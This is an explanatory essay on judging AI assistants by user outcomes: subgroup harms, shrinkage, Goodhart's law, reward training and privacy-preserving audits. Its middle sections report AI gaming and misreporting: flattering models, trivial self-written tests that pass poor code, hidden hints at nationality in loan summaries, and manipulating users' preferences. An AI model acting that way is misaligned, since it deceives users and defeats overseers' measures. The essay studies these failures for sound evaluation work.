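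When outcomes are plentiful, this method deals well with forecasters who each pick the class that suits them. It works less well for small groups, because it needs more data the rarer the rarest group on the list is. It also applies only to forecasts of outcomes. To check predicted effects in the same way, the overseer needs a randomised trial, in which each group's measured effect can stand in for its success rate.

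### Similarity from past ratings

Recommender systems can use collaborative filtering, which treats two people as similar if they have liked and disliked the same things, without needing a description of either person. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) used this method to help readers find worthwhile articles on Usenet, a network of discussion boards with too many posts for anyone to read them all.

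Readers rated each article from 1 to 5 after reading it. The system put the ratings in a table with a column for each reader and a row for each article, and most of the cells were empty. It then calculated the correlation between each pair of readers' ratings of the articles both had rated, from −1 for perfect disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement. To predict a reader's missing rating, it combined other readers' ratings of that article, giving more weight to those whose ratings correlated more strongly with that reader's.

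Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, write the prediction as the reader's own average plus a weighted average of how far other people departed from theirs:

prediction = own mean + [s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ] / [|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₙ|]

Here s is another person's similarity to the reader, and d is that person's rating of the item minus their usual rating. Suppose someone's average rating is 5 out of 10, and three neighbours have rated a new item.

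| Neighbour | Similarity | Departure from own average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |
| B | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | | −1.7 |

The prediction is 5 − 1.7/2.0, or 4.15. Neighbour A has the most influence and disliked the item, so the prediction is below the person's average.

When ratings are measured as departures from each person's average, a harsh rater and a generous one can still count as similar. People who reliably disagree are also useful for prediction. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, the system predicts that Ken will like an article partly because Lee, who usually disagrees with him, rated it low.

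Resnick and colleagues kept a separate table for each discussion group, because people who agree about technical articles may not agree about jokes. Likewise, two tenants with similar housing disputes might respond very differently to advice about drinking. Breese and colleagues tried giving less weight to items that nearly everyone had rated, because a shared popular taste is weak evidence that two people are alike. The fact that both tenants want to keep their homes is weak evidence for the same reason, since most tenants want that.

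### Where the comparison with recommenders breaks down

Recommender systems predict whether someone will like an item, but an overseer wants to know whether help made a difference. Replacing the ratings in a recommender's table with outcomes wouldn't be enough, because the table still wouldn't show what would have happened to the same users without the help.

The method also needs a history of ratings from each person. A Usenet reader might rate dozens of articles in a week, but most tenants rarely face eviction, so their columns would have one entry or none. Even in a four-person trial of GroupLens, users noticed a delay before the predictions became useful. If two people have only two ratings in common, their correlation is nearly always exactly 1 or −1, whatever their tastes. Breese and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming a neutral or slightly negative rating for items that people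 haven't rated. An overseer could hardly assume an outcome for a dispute that never happened, and so has to compare tenants by their characteristics instead, which brings back the reference class problem.

People also choose what they rate, and Breese and colleagues point out that users are more likely to open and rate things they like, so the missing ratings are not a random sample. Resnick and colleagues planned to avoid this problem in their next test by asking every participant to read and rate the same articles. Random assignment serves the same purpose in a trial of an AI assistant.

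They also worried about early ratings. If the first few readers rate an article too highly, others will read it and correct the score, but if the first few dislike it, it may get no more readers. Similarly, an overseer who withdrew the assistant from a group after a few bad results would never learn whether those results were bad luck.

People with unusual tastes probably get the worst predictions, because few others resemble them, and the prediction itself doesn't show this. If the three neighbours' similarities were 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05, the prediction would still be 4.15, because dividing by the total similarity cancels the change. An overseer therefore has to check separately how similar the closest users are. A tenant with an unusual lease on a houseboat may have no comparable users, and a success rate taken from people in flats could be worse than having no rate at all.

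### A good average with losers in it

Even a well-chosen group can contain people whom the help harms. Suppose an AI tutor raises the test scores of 90% of students by 2 points and lowers the scores of the other 10% by 10 points:

average effect = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = +0.8

A tutor that raised every student's score by 0.8 points would have the same average gain. Most people would think it much better, particularly if the students who lost 10 points with the other tutor were already struggling.

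An overseer who suspects which students lose out can confirm it with a fairly small trial. If scores typically vary by 15 points between students, detecting an average gain of 0.8 points takes about 5,500 students in each half of the trial, with the usual 80% chance of detection. Detecting a loss of 10 points takes only about 36 affected students in each half, which means enrolling about 360 students of all kinds in each half. An overseer with twenty suspect groups should apply a stricter test to each, which roughly doubles the number of students needed. The harm can therefore be much easier to detect than the benefit, but only if the overseer tests the right group. If the records don't show anything the affected students have in common, comparing groups will not find them.

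A change in the spread of scores might be a clue, since the students who lose 10 points would widen the range. But if the tutor held back the students who would otherwise have done best, scores would bunch together and the results could look like a success for equality.

### Support staff and small businesses

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) measured differences of this kind among 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. An assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested replies that the workers could send, edit or ignore. Workers with access to it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

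Productivity rose 36% for the least skilled fifth of workers and did not change significantly for the most skilled fifth. The most skilled workers resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Yet these workers followed the AI's suggestions more often over time, so their continued use was not a sign that the assistant was improving their work. Managers decided who got access first, and the study compared changes over time instead of assigning workers at random. A small pilot that did assign workers at random found similar productivity gains.

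*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba with 5,940 support workers who had been in the job for less than a year. About half received an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. On average, access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but made no detectable difference to how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

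| Workers, by ratings before the experiment | Effect of access on ratings |
|---|---|
| lowest fifth | +0.812 |
| second fifth | +0.185 |
| middle fifth | +0.076 |
| fourth fifth | no significant change |
| highest fifth | −0.283 |

Here the average hid a loss as well as large gains. Among the workers with the highest earlier ratings, the share of dissatisfied customers rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 points.

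The figures at the two ends of the table may be too large. Some workers with the worst ratings in one month were just unlucky, and their ratings would recover somewhat without help, just as some of the best would slip. The estimated gain for the lowest fifth, 0.812, is about as large as the entire rise in ratings among those who got the assistant, from 2.18 to 2.98. If that estimate is right, almost none of the rise was natural recovery. However, Ni and colleagues got similar results when they grouped workers by other measures, such as speed, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

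The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted the best workers' routines. Support workers at Alibaba handle several chats at once. For the best workers, using the assistant seemed to increase the time they spent away in other customers' chats, and it slowed their replies. Someone grading one transcript could have noticed the delays, but not that the worker had switched to another customer's chat. The researchers found little sign that the best workers received worse suggestions. These workers used the suggestions in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-performing fifth.

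In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya and measured revenue and profit. They randomised access to a business adviser built on GPT-4, according to the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did just over 15% better with the adviser, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of about 3.5%, which neither group experienced.

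The two kinds of owner asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the gap to which advice the owners chose and how they used it. An evaluator with only the transcripts would have had little reason to grade the two sets of conversations differently. This is among the best evidence for looking at outcomes by group, although the evaluator would also have needed to know how each business was doing beforehand.

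An overseer who applied the call-centre result to Kenya would have expected the weaker owners to gain most. One possible reason the results differed is that a support worker can send a suggested reply unchanged, while a shopkeeper has to judge whether a suggestion such as cutting prices suits the shop. If so, the tenant's assistant could help less capable tenants by drafting a form but harm them by offering a list of strategies. The right comparison group would then depend on the kind of help as well as on the person.

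### Finding the groups in trial data

Prior performance was an obvious trait to examine in these studies. When researchers don't know which trait matters, they can search for it with a method called a causal forest.

The method begins with a tree that divides people in a randomised trial into smaller and smaller groups. In the invented tenant trial, the assistant raised the share who kept their homes by 12 points among tenants of individual landlords and lowered it by 3 points among tenants of companies. Suppose dividing the same tenants by age gives effects of 7 and 5 points. The method splits first by landlord, because the effects differ more between those groups. It then chooses the best split for each group.

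Because some splits will reflect only chance, the researcher uses half of the tenants to choose the splits and the other half to measure the effect in each final group. A forest is many such trees, each grown from a different random sample. To estimate the effect for one tenant, the researcher uses data from everyone else in the trial, giving most weight to those who most often end up in the same final group.

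Users count as similar here if they share the traits that change how the help affects them, which is closer to what an overseer wants than shared tastes. But the forest can use only traits recorded before the help began. Alibaba had four weeks of ratings for every worker, whereas the developer of a public assistant may know nothing about a tenant except what the tenant types. Asking a few questions at the start, such as whether the tenant has been to court before, might improve the comparison more than a better algorithm would. Small groups are also a problem, because a trial of 2,000 tenants might include only 20 who live on houseboats.

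### Pulling small groups towards the average

Results from small groups are erratic. Suppose help truly raises scores by 2 points in each of 50 groups of 20 people, and each group's measured effect has a typical error of 4 points. The worst of the 50 would probably appear to lose about 7 points. An overseer who withdrew the help from whichever group looked worst would usually be reacting to chance.

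Statisticians deal with this by pulling each group's result towards the overall average:

adjusted effect = w × group's effect + (1 − w) × overall effect

The weight w depends on how much true effects differ between groups (a typical difference of τ) and on how uncertain the group's own result is (a typical error of s):

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

If τ is 2 points and s is 4, then w is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. For a group of 20 people with a measured effect of −6,

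adjusted effect = 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 2 = +0.4

An apparent harm of 6 points has become a slight benefit. The weight grows with the size of the group, because s shrinks.

| People in the group | Weight on the group's own result | Adjusted effect if the group's result is −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | +0.4 |
| 27 | 0.25 | 0.0 |
| 80 | 0.50 | −2.0 |
| 320 | 0.80 | −4.4 |

Across many groups, the adjusted figures are more accurate on average than the raw ones, but they can hide real harm to a minority. A small group's results get little weight, so the smaller the group, the more obvious the harm must be before its adjusted figure turns negative. If a company adds noise to small groups' results to protect privacy, those results get even less weight.

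In the example, +0.4 is only the middle of a range. If effects and errors both follow bell curves, there is still a 41% chance that the help harms this group, up from 16% before the overseer saw the group's result. An overseer who saw the 41% would follow up more people like those in the group, rather than conclude from the adjusted figure alone that the group is fine. With ten more people and the same average result, the adjusted effect would be below zero.

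Assuming a bell curve is risky. Suppose instead that, as with the students using the AI tutor, 90% of groups gain 2 points and 10% lose 10, for an overall effect of +0.8. If the measured effect in a group of 20 is −6, there is then a one-in-three chance that the group is losing 10 points, and the best estimate of its effect is about −2. The same 20 results support a small benefit under the bell curve but a substantial loss under this alternative, and 20 people are too few to show which assumption is right.

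An overseer can reduce the danger by pulling a group's result towards those of the most similar groups, such as other company tenants, instead of towards everyone's. The overseer can also recruit extra people from small groups, so that their results need less adjustment. Another option is to use the raw result to choose whose transcripts to read and whom to follow up, and the adjusted result to help decide whether to withdraw the help. Where the possible harm is severe, a 41% chance of it may be reason enough to act.

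### Do evaluators avoid the problem?

Someone who prefers to judge the conversation could see this as a reason not to use groups. A housing lawyer who reads this tenant's transcript doesn't need to decide whether the tenant belongs mainly with company tenants or with people who have new jobs.

Supporters of going by outcomes reply that the lawyer is generalising from groups too. When the lawyer says that a letter like this one usually works, "usually" refers to past clients the lawyer remembers as similar. Nobody has recorded who they were, how many there were or what happened to them. The woman at Franklin's club was also judging one person face to face, and she generalised from a group without admitting it, perhaps without noticing. Reading a transcript doesn't protect against that mistake, and a name or a spelling error in it may even prompt the mistake.

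The reply is right about forecasts, but some of the lawyer's judgments aren't forecasts. The lawyer can spot a wrong filing deadline, for example, without thinking of any other tenant. The lawyer may also notice a detail that no database records, such as a sentence suggesting that the landlord has already accepted a late payment. To judge how much that sentence would matter in court, the lawyer again has to consider how similar cases have gone.

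Other people can check an evaluator's forecasts, like any other records, if the evaluator writes them down. When two lawyers often disagree, the overseer can pick out the tenants for whom one was much more hopeful than the other and see how those tenants fared, as Roth and Tolbert propose for statistical models. At least one of the lawyers will have been wrong about these tenants on average, and they may share a trait that neither lawyer had thought to group tenants by.

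## What happens when the measure becomes the training target

An overseer who knows how comparable users fared can use those results to audit an assistant or to train it. In an audit, the overseer checks how users of a finished model fared and decides whether to keep the model. In training, the developer turns the results into a reward and adjusts the model to increase it. The same figures can be trustworthy in an audit but misleading as a reward, because training changes the behaviour that produced them.

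Developers commonly turn a measure into a training target through reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes it, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the developer scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score can combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise for it. Suppose the assistant gives three kinds of reply to tenants with weak cases, and the developer trains it on the tenants' ratings. The numbers in this example are invented.

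| Kind of reply | Average rating out of 5 | Tenants who keep the home | Share of replies before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confused | 2.0 | 30% | 45% | 0% |
| honest about the weak case | 3.5 | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| falsely hopeful | 4.5 | 40% | 5% | 100% |

Before training, ratings are a fair guide to outcomes. Only 30% of tenants who got the low-rated replies keep their homes, compared with 58% of the rest. A developer who checked the ratings against outcomes would see this pattern, because falsely hopeful replies are too rare to change it. Training then makes every reply falsely hopeful. The average rating rises from 2.9 to 4.5, while the share of tenants who keep their homes falls from 45.5% to 40%.

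Optimising a measure can also disappoint in a milder way. If a score is the true quality of a reply plus a random error, a developer who selects high-scoring replies also selects lucky errors. When both follow bell curves, with a spread of q for quality and e for error,

true gain = gain in score × q² / (q² + e²)

If the two spreads are equal, only half the gain is real. Random errors of this kind shrink the benefit but don't turn it into harm, unlike the falsely hopeful replies.

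### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT when it trained the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The trial before release also relied partly on thumbs ratings, and a model trained to win approval was likely to score well on them. OpenAI had no separate test for flattery.

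The company also used approval to choose which version to release. Engineers made many candidates for the update, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They narrowed these down to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety, then tried the handful on users. The company chose the version that users preferred and were more likely to return to daily. It later withdrew that version and restored one from March, which its chief executive also considered too flattering.

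The case is strong evidence against relying on approval, but it does little to settle whether experts or outcomes should replace it, because OpenAI compared neither the approval figures nor the expert testers' doubts with users' later outcomes. Users were also more likely to come back the next day with the flattering version, so measuring what users do after the conversation doesn't help unless the overseer measures something the user wanted from the help.

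Experiments support the idea that approval rewards flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They nevertheless rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants thought the flattering and critical models equally objective, so asking users whether an assistant is biased would probably not reveal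 the flattery.

The experiments had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the criticism instead of the flattery. Some people in the live chats may also have been in the right, which would make endorsement the correct reply. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions just after the conversation and didn't find out who later reconciled. But rewarding this model for its users' ratings would clearly reward endorsement. Cheng and colleagues recommend training for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction.

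### Rating with hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested a way of doing this called hindsight training, in which the evaluator sees a result before giving a rating and doesn't have to forecast it.

The difference from rating straight away is in whose probabilities count:

foresight value = sum of (probability the user believes after the conversation × value of the outcome)

hindsight value = sum of (probability estimated without the conversation × value of the outcome)

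In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot has no information on the cheapest set's resolution but says it is 8K, and the customer buys it. Suppose the customer is now 95% sure that the set is suitable, although only 30% of such sets are. If a suitable set is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, and the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70, or −0.40. The false claim raises the foresight value but can't raise the hindsight value, which depends on whether the set is actually suitable.

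Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customers. Each simulated customer consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop had served it better. For hindsight training, the customer learned whether its purchase met its requirement before comparing the shops. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each of three settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course.

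The researchers then gave 200 people one shopping task each. Half used a model trained on immediate ratings, and half used a model trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret. Utility was 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable.

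| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The models received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the model that served people better. People who used the model trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

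The outcomes used in training were all simulated, and the tasks were small. For example, a list stated whether a television had 8K resolution, and participants learned the answer within minutes of a purchase that cost them nothing. No list states how a landlord or a judge will respond to a tenant's letter. A simulator could only estimate the response, and training could build the simulator's errors into the assistant. The study also used only ten scenarios with replies written in advance, so it tested far fewer pieces of advice than the number of participants suggests.

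Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the assistant's incentive to deceive, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the assistant said. When they replaced the large simulator with the small assistant model, the trained assistant's average utility in simulated shopping fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 after training on immediate ratings. This supports their argument for shopping, where what the assistant says can't change the product. But a tenant's result depends partly on what the tenant does after reading the advice, so a simulator would need the conversation as input.

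Hindsight also has to cover a long enough period. In the paper's mathematical model, each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and a follow-up that stops after period N can miss up to γᴺ⁺¹ of the total value at stake. If each period is a month and γ is 0.9, a six-month follow-up could miss up to 48% of that value.

The hindsight model learned to score well without being fully helpful. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot had information on two, at $950 and $770, but told the customer that only the $950 one was suitable. In training, the simulated customers had learned whether their own purchase was suitable but nothing about the products they hadn't bought, so they couldn't mark a chatbot down for hiding a better one. Rewarding an assistant for every tenant who keeps their home could likewise teach it to recommend an expensive lawyer and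 leave out a free one.

More recently, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulated users on records of real conversations to produce private reactions and a rating at every turn. Assistants trained on these ratings did as well as assistants trained with a separate model judge, and their training took less than half the computing. But the ratings are still opinions formed during the conversation, not later. If real users reward flattery, an accurate simulation of them will probably reward it too.

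### Rewarding steps instead of results

The opposing argument is that rewarding later results gives a model more ways to raise its score without helping. An assistant for tenants could raise its success rate by discouraging people with difficult cases from using it. Suppose 60 of 100 tenants have an 80% chance of keeping their homes, and the other 40 have a 20% chance. The overall rate is 56%. If the assistant drives away half of the tenants with difficult cases, the rate among those who remain is 65%, though nobody's chances have improved. The overseer can prevent this by counting everyone the company offered the assistant to, as a well-run trial does.

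Other tricks are harder to block. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical assistant that learns to steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. An assistant rewarded for giving tenants what they want could persuade them early on that they would be happier moving out. The tenants would then report success, perhaps sincerely.

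The research organisation Ought (2022) recommended process supervision, which rewards a model for its method instead of its results. It compared this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers trusted before anyone had seen it work, because they understood the plan and the parts. Ought argued that outcome data for tasks such as long-range planning is expensive or impossible to collect, and that capable systems would eventually game whatever results their developers measured. It conceded that training on results nearly always performs better on any single measure.

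Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on school maths problems. They trained one model to imitate worked solutions written by people and another by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the steps. The two models got the final answer wrong about equally often, in 22.3% and 23.5% of problems respectively. But among solutions with a correct final answer, 11.4% from the imitation model contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% from the model rewarded for answers. In one such solution, the model wrote that a character "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right total. The estimates of wrong steps are rough because the human graders often disagreed.

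A maths teacher would care about the wrong steps, but someone who needed only the total would not. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding results where they can be measured reliably and completely, and rewarding steps elsewhere. They expect the choice to matter more outside maths, because in maths a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Manipulating a user, by contrast, can easily leave them satisfied. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* later found that a reward model trained on steps was more reliable in maths than one trained on results, but said it was unknown how far this would hold in other fields.

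Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related method on tasks with more than one stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that come later. Their method credits it only with an overseer's opinion, given in advance, of how useful it will be:

ordinary reward for a step = reward now + discounted later rewards

MONA reward for a step = reward now + overseer's approval

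The overseer can think far ahead but doesn't wait to see what happens. The model therefore gains nothing from an early step that secretly makes a later score easier to earn.

In the main MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor code that passed them. It earned a high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

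The problem returned when the overseer's approval depended on results. In a second task, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each one from its summary. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model read each summary and make its own decision, and they based their approval of the summary on that decision. The model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy responded to the hints. The researchers take this as a warning about hindsight training, which also bases its feedback on simulated results.

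These experiments show that such failures can happen, but they don't show that the failures are common, because the tasks were designed to encourage them. In the loan data, for example, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. MONA also has a drawback, because a model trained with it can't learn a good plan that its overseer fails to recognise as good.

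The two methods mostly address different faults. An assistant can flatter a user in a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent that. They also consider MONA probably unnecessary for current systems, and propose it for future ones whose plans people can't follow. For an assistant that answers a tenant's questions, flattery is the better-documented danger, and hindsight training is the more direct remedy. MONA matters more when an assistant handles a case for months, because it then has many chances to influence what the tenant wants and how people measure success.

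Ought also described a compromise: the developer considers only actions that a human supervisor thinks look good in advance, then chooses among them by their predicted long-term results. For example, a housing lawyer could approve four honest replies to an eviction letter, and the developer could reward the one that had worked best for past tenants. The assistant could then gain nothing by lying to tenants, though it could still choose among the approved replies for a bad reason.

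### Outcomes kept for audits only

The overseer can also keep some outcomes out of training and use them only to check the finished model. Farquhar and colleagues used their better tests this way and found poor code that had scored well on the measured reward. A rising reward alongside flat or falling results on the held-out outcomes is a strong sign that the model has learned to exploit the reward.

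When an assistant has been trained on a measure, the audit needs a different one that the assistant can't easily influence. Suppose the developer rewards the assistant when tenants say their problem is solved, and the assistant learns to talk them into saying so. It will do the same with new tenants, so asking a thousand of them won't show whether they were helped. The audit could instead use court records of who lost their home. Those records would miss a tenant who had been persuaded to leave before the case reached court, so the overseer should check several outcomes.

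An audit also loses value each time the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose ten versions of the assistant are equally good, 60% of tenants keep their homes with any of them, and the overseer audits each on 1,000 tenants. The version with the best result will appear about 2.4 percentage points better than it is, purely by luck. A second audit of that version on new tenants corrects this error. A second audit doesn't help if the version won by exploiting a flaw in the measure, as seems to have happened when OpenAI chose between candidates by how users responded. Choosing among ten versions is much less likely to exploit such flaws than training on millions of conversations, so an audit can stay useful for some time if developers don't consult it often.

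The overseer can slow the decline by telling the developer only whether a version passed, and by changing some of the measures from one audit to the next. An outside body could hold the data, so a developer under commercial pressure couldn't keep adjusting the model until it passed. The developer also has to accept a failing result. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when trials with users look good.

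Keeping outcomes entirely out of training wastes information that could improve the assistant. If an audit shows that tenants who received hopeful letters lost more often, a developer who isn't allowed to respond will go on harming tenants. The developer can respond without using the results as a reward. Housing lawyers can read the transcripts, work out what was wrong with the letters and change the criteria for a good one. The audit then still influences training, but only through a change that a person has understood and can defend. The next audit should use new tenants and at least one outcome that played no part in the change.

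## Privacy, consent and being treated as one of a group

An overseer who audits an assistant against court records has to know which tenants used it and find them in the records months later. An evaluator who grades a transcript doesn't have to do either, so the company can remove the tenant's name and address before anyone reads the conversation and delete the text after it has been graded.

To follow a tenant for six months, the company has to keep a name or account number with a note of the help the tenant received, then add facts about their home, health, job or debts. The combined file is more sensitive than its parts. A court record shows that the tenant lost their home, but the combined file might also show that they had been drinking or had hidden income from the landlord. The longer the company keeps the file, the more chances a thief or the landlord's lawyer has to get it.

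Grading transcripts also puts privacy at risk, because somebody may have to read intimate conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) add that the work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. A trial of outcomes can be run without reading any conversations. The researcher needs to know only which tenants the computer assigned to get the assistant and which tenants kept their homes, and can publish two percentages without quoting anyone. The combined position requires access to both outcomes and transcripts, but for fewer people. Researchers follow up a random sample, and read a few dozen transcripts when a result needs explaining.

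The overseer can also keep the conversations and the court results separate. The company sends an independent research body a list of participants and their trial groups, but none of their conversations. The research body looks up the court results and sends back only averages, so the company never learns which participants lost their homes.

### What published results can give away

Removing names from records protects people much less than it seems to. In 2006 the film company Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that eight ratings with rough dates could single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. By comparing the data with public film reviews, they identified the records of some known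 users and learned their apparent political views.

A tenant's record would be at least as easy to recognise. The landlord knows the date of the eviction letter, the amount owed and the court. If a developer released its follow-up data with only the names removed, the landlord might be able to use those three facts to find the tenant's conversation.

Averages are safer, but someone who compares several of them can sometimes work out one person's result. Suppose a company reports that 12 of 20 houseboat tenants kept their homes, and a week later that 12 of 21 did. Anyone who knows who joined the group that week can tell that this person lost their home. Hiding a small category doesn't always help. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one missing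 conversation must have shown high frustration.

Recommender systems built on collaborative filtering can leak personal information in a similar way. Shops such as Amazon publish lists of what the buyers of one item also bought, and the lists change as people buy things. In 2011, *You Might Also Like*, by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, showed that someone who already knew some of a customer's purchases could infer others from these changes. On the book site LibraryThing, the method could make about 58 guesses per user with half of them right, or 6 with 90% right. In a larger test on the Netflix ratings, it recovered only 4.5% of active users' records at 90% accuracy. It worked best on people with unusual tastes, who have the fewest similar users.

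### Adding noise to an average

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one person. The overseer adds random noise to the result, so that it would have been almost as likely if that person's record had been different:

probability of a result with the real record ≤ e^ε × its probability with any other record in its place

Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so someone who thought it equally likely that a tenant had kept or lost their home could become at most 62% sure of either outcome after seeing the result.

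The amount of noise depends on how far one person could move the result. When every outcome lies between 0 and 1, changing one person's outcome moves the average of n people by at most 1/n. The usual method draws the noise from a distribution centred on zero, with

noise scale = 1 / (n × ε)

With an ε of 0.5, the scale is 1/500, or 0.002, for 1,000 users and 1/10, or 0.1, for 20 users. The scale is also the average size of the noise, so the overseer would misstate the larger group's success rate by an average of 0.2 percentage points and the smaller group's by an average of 10. About one time in twenty, the error in the smaller group's figure would be more than 30 percentage points.

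Chance already makes small groups' results unreliable, so the table compares the error from chance with the error from the noise. It gives both as standard deviations, which for this kind of noise are about 1.4 times the scale, and assumes a true success rate of 62%.

| Users in the group | Noise scale | Typical error from the noise | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
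| 100 | 0.02 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 0.1 | 14 points | 11 points |

Adding noise to protect privacy introduces almost no error for a large group. For the 20 houseboat tenants, it raises the typical error from 11 points, which was already too large, to about 18. Overseers look at small groups because a good average can hide a harmed minority, but the noise obscures the results of small groups most.

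The problem grows with the number of results. Each published figure that includes a tenant weakens that tenant's protection, because the values of ε add up. If every tenant belongs to ten overlapping groups and the overseer wants a total ε of 0.5, each figure can have an ε of only 0.05. The noise scale for 20 people is then 1, as large as the whole range from total failure to total success. Monthly monitoring has the same effect. The overseer could allow a larger ε for small groups, but that would give the weakest protection to the people who are easiest to recognise.

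A better solution is to add noise only to the published figures. A few trusted analysts can examine the exact figures for houseboat tenants in a secure system and decide whether to follow up more of them. Outsiders then have to trust the analysts about small groups, because they can't check those results.

### What Clio and similar tools can measure

AI companies have built tools that let them study conversations without staff reading them. The best documented is Clio, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, now calls Anthropic Insights. A model reads a sample of conversations and answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted, while leaving private details out of its answers. The system groups similar answers and discards any group with too few users or conversations. A model then writes a short description of each remaining group, and a further check removes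 descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions and the counts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. On nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such a guarantee is hard to apply to written summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a copy of the system and invented medical chats to show that these summaries can leak a person's medical history. In Anthropic's later privacy audit, outside testers from Imperial College London had two weeks with the published results of three studies and could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues dispute that the audit rules out such leaks. Anthropic considers an attack that plants conversations possible but impractical. It plans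 to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which should improve privacy but will remove small groups from more studies.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google tool with a formal privacy guarantee, which applies differential privacy when it groups conversations and picks the keywords for each summary. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used it on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. All their statistics together had an ε of at most 0.04, far stricter than the 0.5 in the example above. If an overseer used all of that ε on one average outcome, the added noise would have a scale of 0.025 for 1,000 users. For 20 users, the scale would be 1.25, which is wider than the range of possible results.

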